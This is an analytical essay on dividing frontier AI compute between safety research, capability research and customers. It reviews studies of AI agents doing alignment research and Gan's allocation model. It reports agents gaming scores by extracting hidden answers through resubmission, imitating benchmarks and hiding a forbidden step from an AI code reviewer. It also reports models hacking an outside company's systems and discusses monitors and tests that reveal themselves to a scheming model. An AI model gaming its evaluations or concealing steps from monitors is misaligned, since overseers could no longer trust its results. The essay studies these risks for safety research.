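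In the ten cases without spillover, not knowing adds at most 0.28 percentage points of risk. Overlooking spillover can add more, up to 5.9 points in one of the paper's main cases. Learning whether spillover exists would eliminate that added risk, but learning whether safety research is weak would not reduce it. This is because safety research with spillover delays better models less, so customers lose less, and a regulator who knew this would have required more safety research.

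The risk figures come from an assumed scenario, so 5.9 points is not a forecast. But the scenario suggests that an auditor with limited time might learn more by checking whether a few large safety projects improve capability than by debating how to label a thousand small ones.

Checking this is hard, but researchers have tried something similar with benchmarks. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart, Khoja and colleagues compared dozens of models' scores on safety benchmarks with the models' general capability, which they measured by combining scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning into one number. Scores on many of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with that number, so models did better on them simply by being more capable. The title is their term for presenting such improvement as progress on safety.

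The finding that safety scores tend to rise with capability across models is a good reason to distrust a developer that cites rising scores as proof of safety research. It is weaker evidence about spillover, which runs the other way, from safety work to capability. A model that gives fewer false answers because it knows more has still improved, but it would have done so without a safety team. Compute that a team used to raise that score might therefore have been better used on a problem that stronger models do not fix by themselves, such as deliberate deception.

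### Counting papers and people

Outsiders lack figures for compute, so they often count publications instead. For *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) collected the technical safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published from January 2022 to July 2024, and sorted the 80 they found into nine research approaches. This kind of classification shows which safety problems the companies were willing to work on in public and which they left to others.

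Safety's share of the papers AI companies publish is a poor guide to how they divide their compute. A paper count gives equal weight to a paper that needed a few hours on a single chip and one that needed a whole series of models trained from scratch. Companies also have more reason to publish safety research than capability research, since a method for catching deception helps everyone, while a cheaper way to train models helps competitors. Safety's share of published papers could therefore be much larger than its share of the work. If AI agents start to write most papers, paper counts will be an even less reliable measure.

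Headcounts are a somewhat better measure, because researchers are expensive and take time to hire. They also capture research that needs little compute, which a compute share undercounts. But a headcount would not have shown that OpenAI's Superalignment team was short of compute. Headcounts are also becoming less informative as AI agents do more of the work, because two teams of the same size may now have very different amounts of AI labor available.

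Headcounts, like compute shares, depend on definitions. After the security incidents of summer 2026, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. The hypothetical developer with 1,000 researchers, 150 of them in safety, could do the same and count the engineers as safety staff. It could then report that safety had grown from 15 to 26 percent of the enlarged group without adding anyone to its alignment or interpretability teams.

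Some of the work these engineers do protects against dangerous AI. Better security makes it harder to steal a model and harder for an agent to escape the systems meant to contain it. Reliability work mainly keeps the service running, and privacy work protects customers' data. A company should do both, but neither has much to do with whether the next model will pursue the goals its developers intend. The engineers came from product work, so the move probably took little from capability research, and there is no sign that it gave safety research more chips.

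OpenAI's response is closer to safety research. Ghaffary reports that the company paused some training after finding that its models had hacked the systems of Hugging Face, a startup. It also added monitoring and tested new restrictions on its strongest models. Experiments on whether a monitor catches a misbehaving agent are safety research by almost any definition, and could help with later models. Running the monitor every day afterwards is an operating cost. OpenAI would need to report the two separately for anyone to tell how much its safety research had grown.

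Developers also bear costs for safety that counts of chips or staff don't include. Gan notes that Anthropic's filing describes delayed releases and limits on who could use new models at first, so that protections could keep up. A delay can cost more in lost sales than months of alignment experiments. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks the company plays down its willingness to bear real costs for safety because it wants to look like a normal business to investors. If he is right, Anthropic may be giving up more for safety than its accounts suggest. But a delayed release adds to safety research only if someone uses the time and the chips for that research.

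## How well do AI agents do safety research?

A developer that gives safety a larger share of its automated research capacity can run more agents and experiments on safety, but this makes models safer only if the agents' research is sound and people can tell whether it is. A wrong result that people believe can be worse than no result, because the developer may then release a model it would otherwise have held back.

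In recent experiments, agents did well on safety problems for which people had already defined a score, but badly on open research questions, where the agents had to decide what would count as a good answer. Much of the disagreement about automated safety research is over how much of the important work people can score or check in some other way.

### A weak model teaching a strong one

The best-known success is an Anthropic experiment with nine agents working in parallel (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, April 2026). The agents worked on how to train a strong model when the only teacher is a weaker one, a problem that OpenAI's Superalignment team had worked on in 2023. In both studies, the weak model stands in for human overseers.

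Both models were small, with about 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). In the main task, the strong model had to learn which of two chatbot answers people prefer, using the weak model's error-prone labels. The agents tried to raise the "performance gap recovered":

PGR = (P − W) / (S − W)

Here W is the weak teacher's accuracy, S is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels, and P is the strong model's accuracy after training with the method under test. A PGR of 0 means the strong model did no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it did as well as it would have with correct labels. If the teacher is right 60 percent of the time and the strong model could reach 80 percent with correct labels, a PGR of 0.23 means 64.6 percent accuracy and a PGR of 0.97 means 79.4 percent.

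Two researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a best score of 0.23. The agents, running on Claude Opus 4.6, reached 0.97 within five days, after a combined 800 hours of work.

This comparison favors the agents. The two authors were adjusting existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. If the authors worked eight hours a day, they put in 112 hours between them, about a seventh of the agents' total. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so part of the 0.97 may come from tailoring answers to the test. These differences probably don't explain the whole gap, though.

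People also did some of the hardest work before the agents started. They chose the problem, built the datasets, defined the score and gave each agent a different broad direction to explore. Without assigned directions, the agents soon settled on a few similar ideas and ended with a lower score. Anthropic says that setting the direction was the only meaningful role a human played. That is true of the days when the agents were running, but people had already contributed to the research by turning a vague worry about supervising smarter models into a measurable score.

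The methods transferred unevenly to new settings. The best one also worked on math and coding problems, while a second worked on math but failed on code. Wen and colleagues then took a method that had scored 0.78 and tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training systems. The improvement was half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect they implemented the method poorly, but also say the agents' ideas tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data at hand. They do not report trying the method that scored 0.97 at that scale.

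Some agents raised their scores without solving the problem. On the math task, one found that the most common answer to a question was often correct, so it could label answers without learning anything from the weak teacher. On the coding task, agents ran the programs to see which ones worked. Agents also extracted hidden answers by changing a single prediction, resubmitting and checking whether the score went up. The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others.

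### Ten known failures

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested agents on a wider range of safety problems. It covered ten kinds of model misbehavior, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). For each one, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours to find a training method that reduced it.

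Each agent proposed a method, wrote a short paper describing it, trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip and received a score. The score was the fraction of the gap to perfect performance that the training closed, averaged over three to five public benchmarks so that a method scored zero if it did not improve all of them. A method also scored zero if it clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, math or ability to follow instructions. Without this rule, an agent could score well on jailbreak resistance by training a useless model that refused every request.

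For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The improvements held in models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large and, for nearly every failure, in simulated conversations where another model tried to provoke the bad behavior. But the improvements were partial. In two test runs on sycophancy, for example, the agents closed between 23 and 29 percent of the gap to a perfect score.

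Chen and colleagues also asked 28 AI safety researchers to propose methods. The researchers had an average of 2.5 years' experience in the field, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours per idea and produced 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to do so.

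The paper cautions that this is not a direct comparison. The human researchers never saw a result, so they could not revise their ideas, whereas the agents' winning method was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. With that many attempts, some will score well partly by luck. On three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's other abilities, which is not very surprising for first drafts that nobody could debug. The paper concludes that people and agents should divide the work: people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine those methods.

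A second comparison is fairer, because agents did the testing and revising on both sides. Agents started from a human researcher's idea in 30 runs and chose their own starting point in another 30, and the results were about the same. For problems like these, an experienced researcher's opening idea seems to add little once agents have read the literature and can test hundreds of variations. People still contributed by choosing the benchmarks, which mattered because the improvement did not generalize when agents optimized for only one benchmark.

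Monitoring found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4 percent. In most of these cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. In others, an agent built training data to imitate a benchmark or hid a forbidden step from the AI reviewer that approved its code. None of the methods that the paper reports as successes came from this cheating. But the 2.4 percent includes only the cheating caught by the monitor, which was also Claude Opus 4.8.

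The paper's last experiment is the closest to what a developer would want from automated safety research. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, it tested more than 50 sets of training data. The best set had only about 2,400 examples and brought the model to 65 percent on an automated audit of the ten failures, close to the 72 percent scored by the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. However, Sonnet 5 was optimizing for that audit, while a released model also has to behave well in many situations the audit doesn't cover.

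Both of these studies come from Anthropic and its fellowship program, and the company benefits if people believe its models can do safety research. The researchers have published their code, so outsiders can repeat the experiments on small models, but not the one on Opus 4.8.

### When there is no score to raise

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on research questions without giving it a score to improve. They obtained the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. The agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days to answer each question, with $3,000 of model use and additional chips for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

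One of the study's two questions came from researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute. It was about the personas that language models adopt and how well developers can control them, which is close to alignment. The other was an ordinary machine learning question about how to detect when a model for tabular data receives data unlike its training data. The study is therefore mainly evidence about open-ended AI research, with one case near safety.

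The authors rejected both papers, scoring the one on personas 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. The agents had no trouble with the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashed machines and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to fix a software bug, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing.

The agents lacked judgment. The one studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small and unconvincing tests. When AI reviewers repeatedly told them that their drafts were not good enough, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of rethinking the research. One agent tried a few ways of detecting unusual data and, when they failed, concluded that no method of that type could work, which the human reviewer called "a huge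 leap".

Both agents also finished with more than half of their model budget unused, although they could see how much remained and were told to use it. A larger safety share would therefore not have helped them.

Some details are encouraging. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating, and the agents dropped appealing claims when their own experiments contradicted them. The original authors thought the agents' first hypotheses were similar to their own, and they found a few minor results interesting. The papers were also so plainly bad that nobody would have relied on them, which makes them less dangerous than papers that are wrong but convincing.

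Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. A repeat of one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced the same kinds of failure, so the problem was not specific to Claude. The problem may not last, though. Before the experiment, nine of eleven collaborators wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on engineering errors they could not resolve. The researchers plan to test newer models.

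### What would 1 percent of the compute bill buy?

The agents in the April experiment cost about $22.50 an hour, including their experiments. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $5.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026. At the agents' hourly rate, 1 percent of that, or $55.6 million, would pay for about 2.5 million agent-hours, enough to run about 1,100 agents continuously for the whole quarter. This is an illustration, not an estimate of anything Anthropic does.

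The result depends heavily on which costs the hourly figure includes. Chen and colleagues put the cost of their agents at roughly $4 an hour, but that covers only running the agent, not the chip on which it trains models. Both studies also used small models for nearly all of their experiments. The last row of the table shows the result if work on larger models added $200 an hour, a number invented for illustration.

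| What an agent-hour includes | Cost per hour | Hours for $55.6 million | Agents running all quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the agent only | $4 | 13.9 million | 6,400 |
| Agent and small experiments | $22.50 | 2.5 million | 1,100 |
| Agent and larger experiments | $222.50 | 250,000 | 110 |

The agents cost $22.50 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour paid to the human researchers in the August study. At the human rate, the same $55.6 million would pay for about 370,000 hours of work, not counting the cost of any experiments. An hour of agent work is therefore the better purchase if it is worth more than about 15 percent of an hour of human work.

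Whether it is worth that much depends on the task. When results can be scored well, agents can make 150 attempts and keep the best, so it hardly matters if most of the hours produce nothing useful. On an open question like the ones in the July study, another thousand hours of the same work might produce only more rejected papers. Agents running on the same model also tend to have the same ideas, as the April agents did when nobody assigned them directions, so a thousand of them may explore far fewer ideas than a thousand people would.

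For now, developers could run out of well-posed problems before they run out of agents. Wen and colleagues say that the main bottleneck is shifting from proposing and running ideas to designing evaluations that agents can optimize without exploiting flaws in the evaluations. People still do most of that design work. But agents could help indirectly with vaguer problems that they cannot yet handle, by saving researchers time on well-defined ones.

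### Can people check the work?

OpenAI's 2022 plan for automating alignment research assumed that judging such work is easier than producing it. Jan Leike, who helped write the plan and is also an author of Anthropic's April study, has defended this assumption for years. In his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he claims that it holds for academic research, including alignment research. He concedes that checking is sometimes harder than producing. For example, signing your name is easier than telling whether a scribble is really your signature.

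The April experiment offers some support for this. The researchers spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' methods than they would have needed to come up with them. They expect both to become harder, because agents rewarded only for results will eventually produce ideas that people struggle to follow.

Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), thinks the answer depends on the kind of research. Some work aims to raise a number, and people can check whether it went up. Other work resembles normal science, where people ask whether an experiment was sound, whether the explanation fits the rest of the data and whether its predictions hold up. Scientists disagree about these questions but have settled a great many of them over time. Carlsmith puts much of alignment research in this category. The rest is conceptual research, which people can evaluate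 only by thinking about it, as in philosophy or long-range forecasting. He notes that people have a much weaker record of reaching agreement in those fields.

Carlsmith proposes starting with research that people can test. Agents could do a huge amount of it, and some of that work could improve the methods for checking everything else. For example, agents might study how well a model trained on problems that people can grade performs on harder problems that people can't. He also expects commercial pressure to help, because companies need to evaluate AI work in biology, engineering and capability research too.

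A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Can we safely automate alignment research* argues that capability research has an advantage that alignment research may never have, because developers can ultimately measure capability by something like revenue and can try again after a failure. Alignment depends on human judgment that may be wrong, and some failures might be permanent. Carlsmith largely agrees. He thinks it is very possible that capability research is inherently easier to automate, and that restraint in building stronger models is important even if alignment research is successfully automated.

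The August study shows that agents can improve models on benchmarks for deception and sycophancy. But a good score on a deception benchmark is only indirect evidence that a model will be honest when the stakes are high, and someone still has to judge how much that evidence is worth. This limitation is a stronger argument against relying on automated alignment research than against doing it.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, focus on that judgment. They work at the UK AI Security Institute and argue that automated research could lead a developer to trust a dangerous model even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

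1. Before using a new model, a developer needs an overall estimate of how likely it is to be secretly pursuing goals of its own.
2. Nobody can measure this directly, because it would be too dangerous to put the model in a position to do serious harm and see what happens. Researchers have to rely on indirect tests and judge what they imply.
3. People make systematic mistakes in such judgments, and agents trained on human approval learn to produce work that people approve of. The errors that remain will tend to be the ones that reviewers miss.
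4. In most sciences, later experiments expose earlier errors. Here, the first clear sign of an error could be a disaster.

The third step is an old worry about this plan. A commenter on *[Link] A minimal viable product for alignment* wrote that rewarding strategies because they look promising to a human reviewer also rewards strategies that fool the reviewer. If this is right, Leike's comparison with academic research is weaker, because human authors mostly want to be correct as well as to get past the referees. The effect could be small while agents' mistakes are easy to spot, as they were in the July study, and grow as the agents' work becomes more polished.

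Agents can also make mistakes that reviewers aren't used to looking for. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that builds a test of whether a model is scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py". If the model can see the file name, the name reveals that it is being tested, so good behavior is only weak evidence that it isn't scheming. A human researcher would be unlikely to make this mistake, so a reviewer might not think to check for it.

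A large body of automated research may also be less reassuring than it looks. Suppose ten studies all find that a model is safe, and each has a 10 percent chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If all ten instead rely on the same assumption, which has a 10 percent chance of being false, the chance is one in ten. Studies by copies of the same agent are especially likely to share assumptions, so a developer that runs ten times as many may gain very little confidence.

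Omissions are also hard to check. Another commenter on Carlsmith's essay points out that a person can usually verify an AI reviewer's claim that an analysis is missing something, but has nothing to verify when the reviewer says that nothing is missing. In the July study, the AI reviewers raised many of the same criticisms as the human experts, but they listed the fatal flaws alongside minor ones. None of the agents' papers they reviewed was good, so the study cannot show whether they recognize good research or just reject everything.

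Reviewing also takes time. Suppose the 2.5 million agent-hours in the earlier illustration produced one result for every 800 hours, or about 3,100 results a quarter. If a person needed a 40-hour week to check each one properly, the developer would need about 240 full-time staff to check them all. It could have AI reviewers discard most of the results first, as the August study did with its code monitors, but then it would depend on their judgment. A developer that moves agents into safety research without adding people to check their work could end up with a backlog or results that nobody has examined carefully.

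All of these difficulties arise with well-meaning agents, and an untrustworthy model could also do poor safety research on purpose.

The two sides disagree more about future work than about current work. Bowkis and colleagues accept that people can catch many of today's errors fairly easily. Leike told Transformer, in *No, alignment isn’t solved*, that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode" because models are not yet really superhuman. The experiments so far cannot show whether people will be able to check research by superhuman models.

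Researchers could learn more about this before such models exist. Bowkis and colleagues propose a test in which one team tells agents to hide errors in a collection of research papers and a second team, with its own agents, tries to find them. They also propose having non-experts judge work that experts can already grade, to measure how much different ways of using AI improve the non-experts' judgments. Both tests would use some of the compute allocated to safety to check research instead of producing more of it.

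## How much should safety get, and who should give it up?

Researchers have proposed several figures for how much research should go to safety, but they measure these against different totals, and most of the figures are judgments about priorities. Gan gives the most detailed calculation in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, and also considers whether the extra chips for safety should come from customers or from capability research.

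### A third of the budget, or ten years

The best-known target is for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues called for this in *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress*, a 2024 article in Science, as Gan reports. They also warned that safety research was lagging.

That would be a large change. If the illustrative developer from earlier raised safety's share of its research from 6 percent to a third, it would do 7.8 times as much safety research per capability level with linear returns, or 2.8 times as much with square-root returns. Each capability level would take 41 percent longer to reach. But the target is for a budget, which pays for staff as well as chips, and "ethical use" could include a lot of work unrelated to whether a model can be trusted. A developer could therefore meet the target while giving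 safety much less than a third of its research compute.

A proposal in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* would reserve at least 25 percent of all compute for safety research and 70 percent for outside customers. That leaves 5 percent for capability research, so safety would get five sixths of the compute not used for customers. This is much more demanding than the proposal for a third, even though 25 percent is less than a third.

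Other plans start from the time available for safety work. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) ranks plans by the political will they need. Plan A relies on strong international cooperation and allows about ten years for safety work and a slow, controlled transition to very powerful AI. Under Plan B, the US government secures one to three years. Under Plan C, a leading company uses its lead of two to nine months, then hands the work over to AI systems quickly and perhaps clumsily. Under Plan D, a small team inside a company does what it can with limited compute and very little institutional support.

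Extra time can be worth more to safety research than a larger share of compute. The hypothetical developer with 50,000 research chips uses 4,000 of them for safety. If it spent a six-month lead using all its research chips for safety, it would get 25,000 chip-years of safety research, which would take more than six years at its usual rate. A developer under Plan C should therefore care a great deal about how it uses its lead. Under Plan D, the developer has no such period, so the team depends on whatever share of the compute it can get.

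### An economist's answer

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, asks how much a whole country should spend. US government agencies typically value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual US GDP per person. Spreading that amount over two decades could justify spending 5 percent of GDP a year, if the spending works.

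His model replaces that last condition with a number. The best share of income to spend, s, satisfies

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

where δ is the risk of extinction, V is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption, and η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. Using $10 million for a life makes V about 180. With a risk of 1 percent and a deliberately low η of 0.01, the right side is 1.8 percent, so it would be worth spending nearly 2 percent of GDP.

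In Jones's main scenario, optimal spending is much higher, at 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years. The scenario assumes that spending could eliminate at most half of a 1 percent risk, and that spending a full year's GDP would eliminate a quarter of the risk. Across 10 million simulations with other values, optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent, and it was at least 1 percent in about two thirds of them. These figures all exclude people who are not yet born. Giving future generations a modest weight raises the main scenario's figure to 29.5 percent.

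These numbers are so large because of the value Jones assigns to a life, but that value is fairly conventional, and halving it still leaves 8.3 percent. His assumption about the effectiveness of spending is harder to defend, because he had to choose it without data. In his approximation, spending is worthwhile only if its effectiveness, multiplied by the number of years and by what people would pay to remove the avoidable risk, is more than 1. His main values give ½ × 10 × 0.6, or 3. If spending were a fifth as effective, the product would be 0.6 and the best amount to spend would be zero, as it is in a third of his simulations.

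A share of GDP is also hard to convert into a share of compute. At Jones's figure of $85,000 per person, 1 percent of US GDP is roughly $290 billion a year, about 16 times what Anthropic was spending on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Anthropic could not have reached that amount even by using every chip for safety. Jones gives a good reason to think that society spends too little on the problem, but a developer's supply of chips is roughly fixed over the next few months, so any additional chips for safety must come from other uses.

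### Gan's model

Gan starts with a developer that divides its compute into three shares:

x + s + i = 1

The developer starts by spending 50 percent of all its compute on capability research (x), 5 percent on safety research (s) and 45 percent on serving customers (i). Safety therefore gets about 9 percent of the compute used for research, somewhat more than the 6 percent that Anthropic estimated for its week in July.

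The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can fully automate coding and ends when it outperforms top human experts at virtually all intellectual work. At the starting split, this takes 18 months. Capability advances at a pace of

φ × (x × K)^½

where K is the developer's compute, which doubles every six months, and φ is how productive the current model makes capability research. φ rises tenfold over the period, because better models do better research. The exponent of one half is the elasticity of the pace with respect to compute. It means that a developer that halves its capability share still moves at 71 percent of its former pace. Halving the share for the whole period would delay the end by only 4.1 months, partly because the slower developer reaches the later levels when it has more chips.

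Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S. Each month the stock grows by

0.086 × [½ + ½ √(s / 0.05)]

The first ½ represents learning that needs no compute of its own, such as what a developer finds out by watching models in use. The rest grows with the square root of the share of compute that safety gets, not the number of chips.

Danger in any month is

(h + k × pace) × e^(−S)

where h is the danger of having a model of the current strength in use for a month, and k is the danger of each step to a stronger one. Both rise with capability. The last factor is the protection that safety knowledge provides. Adding about 0.69 to S halves all later danger, so the formula for learning can be restated as the time a developer needs to halve the danger of any given model:

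| Safety's share of all compute | Months of research to halve danger |
|---|---|
| 5% | 8.0 |
| 14.8% | 5.9 |
| 25% | 5.0 |
| 100% | 2.9 |

These returns are steeply diminishing. A developer that gives safety 20 times as many chips learns less than three times as fast.

Catastrophe here means permanently losing control of AI. To calculate its probability, Gan adds up the monthly danger over the whole period. If the total is H, the probability is 1 − e^(−H). He sets the danger levels so that the starting split leads to a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, or an H of about 1.39.

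### What a larger share buys

If capability research keeps its 50 percent share and customers give up about 10 percentage points to safety, safety's share rises from 5 to 14.8 percent and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57.7 percent. The developer learns only 36 percent faster, but the gains accumulate, and by month 18 danger is 43 percent lower than it would have been with a 5 percent share.

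The 14.8 percent isn't the share that Gan thinks safety should have. It follows from a limit he sets on how much customers may lose, which in his main comparisons is 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the takeoff period. Customers in the model value the square root of the service they get, so cutting their share from 45 to 35.2 percent costs them less than 12 percent of its value. Other limits allow other shares:

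| Services customers give up | Customers' share | Safety's share | Risk, same share throughout | Risk, best timing found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 5% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| 11.5% | 35.2% | 14.8% | 57.7% | 51.0% |
| 34.5% | 19.3% | 30.7% | 40.9% | 36.0% |
| 69.1% | 4.3% | 45.7% | 31.2% | 30.0% |

The model estimates the loss of service and the risk for each row. To choose a row, someone has to decide how much present service to give up for a lower risk, which is the kind of question Jones tries to answer. If the proposal for a third of research budgets meant a third of research compute, and all of it came from customers' share, safety and customers would each have 25 percent of compute. Customers would lose about a quarter of their services, and the risk would be between 40.9 and 57.7 percent.

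The last column shows what a developer gains by doing more of the safety research early. For the same loss of 11.5 percent of services, a plan that gives safety 25.8 percent of compute at first and then returns to 5 percent reduces the risk to 52.1 percent. A twelve-step plan that starts with more than a third of compute on safety reduces the risk to 51.0 percent. Early research helps because its findings protect against nearly all of the later danger, and because customers lose less while there are fewer chips and the models are weaker.

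"Early" can be misleading here because Gan measures it by capability, and progress speeds up over time. Under the simpler plan, safety's share drops back when the developer has covered 30 percent of the distance to the final capability level, which is month 12 of 18 by his formula for the dates. Under the twelve-step plan, the share falls to 5 percent at about month 15. A developer following either plan would have a large safety program for most of the period.

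When Gan lets the developer cut capability research too, the best plans cut it mostly at the start, because an early delay gives safety knowledge more time to build up before every later capability level. The AI Futures Project takes nearly the opposite view and wants to slow down late, when the risk is highest and smarter AI can help with alignment. It objects that a fixed cap on capability compute adds most of its extra time at low capability levels, when time is less useful.

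This disagreement probably depends on how much better AI gets at safety research. Gan's main scenario assumes that capability research becomes ten times as productive over the period while the productivity of safety research stays the same. Even if safety productivity tripled, safety's share should still fall relative to customers'. The ratio should rise only if safety productivity grew by more than 3.2 times, and fast enough to outweigh the value of protecting against danger sooner. If automated alignment researchers work as well as OpenAI hopes, they could easily exceed that threshold, which would give a developer a reason to save compute for them. Experiments so far suggest that agents might exceed it on problems with a score, but give little reason to expect this on open questions.

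### Customers or capability research?

A developer could also take the chips from capability research. This delays stronger models, so safety researchers have longer to prepare for each one. In Gan's main scenario, moving one percentage point from capability research to safety delays the end of the period by 0.11 months, a little over three days. It also removes 25 percent more danger than moving the same point from customers.

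The delay has a cost for customers too. They wait longer for better models, and they wait longer for the chips that capability research no longer needs once the period is over. Gan considers two extremes:

- If customers can use all of those chips, their share jumps to 95 percent at the end. This would raise the value of their service by 64 percent, so each month of delay is expensive. Taking compute from capability research then removes about a quarter less danger, per unit of service lost, than taking it from customers. Customers should pay.
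- If customers can't use any of those chips, perhaps because the developer built them for training and they serve customers poorly, their share goes back to 45 percent. Delay costs much less, and taking compute from capability research removes about a third more danger per unit of service lost. Capability research should pay as well.

The two sources are equally good if customers can use 63.5 percent of compute after the period ends. Because this is a future share, a developer can't tell from how much customers use today whether it will be above or below 63.5 percent.

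The current split also matters because a developer with 65 percent of its compute in capability research loses proportionally less by giving up one point than a developer with 50 percent does. At 65 percent, the delay per point is 0.09 months instead of 0.11, and the threshold is 97.4 percent instead of 63.5 percent. Safety keeps 5 percent, so customers can use at most 95 percent, which is below the threshold. Capability research should therefore give up the compute, whatever happens to the chips afterwards. This holds once capability research has more than about 64 percent of the compute.

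Gan places Anthropic above that line because at least 73 percent of its compute spending goes to things other than serving paying customers. However, that figure includes safety research and free users. Excluding both could lower the minimum to about 62 percent, so Anthropic could be on either side of the line.

When the sacrifice is small, timing matters more than whether the chips come from customers or capability research. With the 11.5 percent limit and chips that customers can't use later, letting the developer cut capability research lowers the risk from 57.7 to 54.8 percent if the shares stay constant, and by less than one percentage point if the developer also chooses the best timing. The source matters more when the sacrifice is large, because each additional chip taken from customers does more harm than the last. Above a limit of about 30 percent of services, taking chips from capability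 research is the smaller sacrifice even if customers could use every chip later.

Compared with Gan's starting split, the AI Futures Project's minimum shares give safety 20 points more and customers 25 more, all taken from capability research, which falls from 50 percent to 5. Gan's pace formula implies that this would delay the end of the period by about 15 months. He allows only 12, a limit based on the project's own estimate of how long a rival would need to catch up. But the project expects some of the safety research to advance capability too, by as much as another 5 percent of compute would. Such spillover usually counts against a safety rule, but here it shortens the delay to about 10 months, which is within the limit.

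### Which results survive?

Gan varied his assumptions one at a time, and in some cases the threshold for who should give up capacity changed a lot. The last two columns of the table apply the threshold to the two extremes described above.

| Assumption changed | Threshold | If customers can use all the freed chips | If they can use none |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | Customers pay | Capability research pays too |
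| Takeoff takes 9 or 36 months | About 61% | Customers pay | Capability research pays too |
| Capability research starts at 35% of compute | 46.6% | Customers pay | Customers pay |
| Capability research starts at 65% of compute | 97.4% | Capability research pays too | Capability research pays too |
| Pace responds less to compute (elasticity 0.3) | 98.2% | Capability research pays too | Capability research pays too |
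| Pace responds in full proportion (elasticity 1) | 41.1% | Customers pay | Customers pay |
| Nine tenths of safety learning needs no compute | 116.0% | Capability research pays too | Capability research pays too |
| Customers value extra service less (fourth root) | 239.9% | Capability research pays too | Capability research pays too |
| Safety research is a tenth as productive | 38.2% | Customers pay | Customers pay |

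A threshold above 100 percent means that capability research should pay no matter what customers can use.

The answer hardly changes with the length of the takeoff, the way danger builds up or the starting level of risk. If the starting risk is 25 percent instead of 75 percent, customer-funded safety reduces it to 16.3 percent, or 13.8 percent with better timing, and the threshold stays the same.

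The answer does change with the assumptions about customers and about how research responds to compute, which are the ones a developer might dispute. Gan notes that short-run estimates of how demand for AI models responds to price imply that the value of extra service falls off very quickly. This would push the threshold far above 100 percent, so capability research should give up the compute. This evidence is only suggestive, because demand may respond more in the long run as businesses find new uses for cheaper AI. Still, together with the large research shares at some developers, it makes taking compute from customers look like the weaker of the model's two answers.

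The benefit of doing safety research early is more robust, at least within the model. Doing it early lowered the risk by 0.5 to 8.5 points under every alternative assumption Gan tested about how danger builds up.

The risk levels are much less reliable. The 75 percent comes from the AI Futures Project, which offered it "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about how hard alignment is. According to Gan, Greenblatt gives the same figure for a takeoff with almost no safety effort, but that is also a judgment rather than a measurement.

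Gan's figure for the productivity of safety research has an even weaker basis. The AI Futures Project guessed that a system of outside risk assessors could bring the risk down to around 40 percent. Gan treats this as the effect of a 12-month pause at the beginning, which the project never claimed, and works out how productive safety research would have to be for the pause to achieve it. If the pause left a risk of 30 percent, the best plan in which customers give up the capacity would leave a risk of 43.2 percent instead of 51.0, and if the pause left 50 percent, the plan would leave 58.1.

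The model also assumes that the danger stops at the end of the period, on the grounds that an extremely capable AI still under control can help align its successors. When Gan lets the danger continue at full strength, declining only as knowledge grows, a plan that gives 14.5 percent to safety reduces the risk only from 99.98 to 99.25 percent. The 51 percent figure is therefore little comfort if the danger might not end there.

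Gan models one developer and represents its rivals only by the 12-month limit on delay. The modeled developer follows the rule, has no aims of its own and can't relabel its work. Its chip supply grows at the same rate however the rule affects its revenue. A real developer that lost customers to a competitor might buy fewer chips, which would slow all its research, including safety research.

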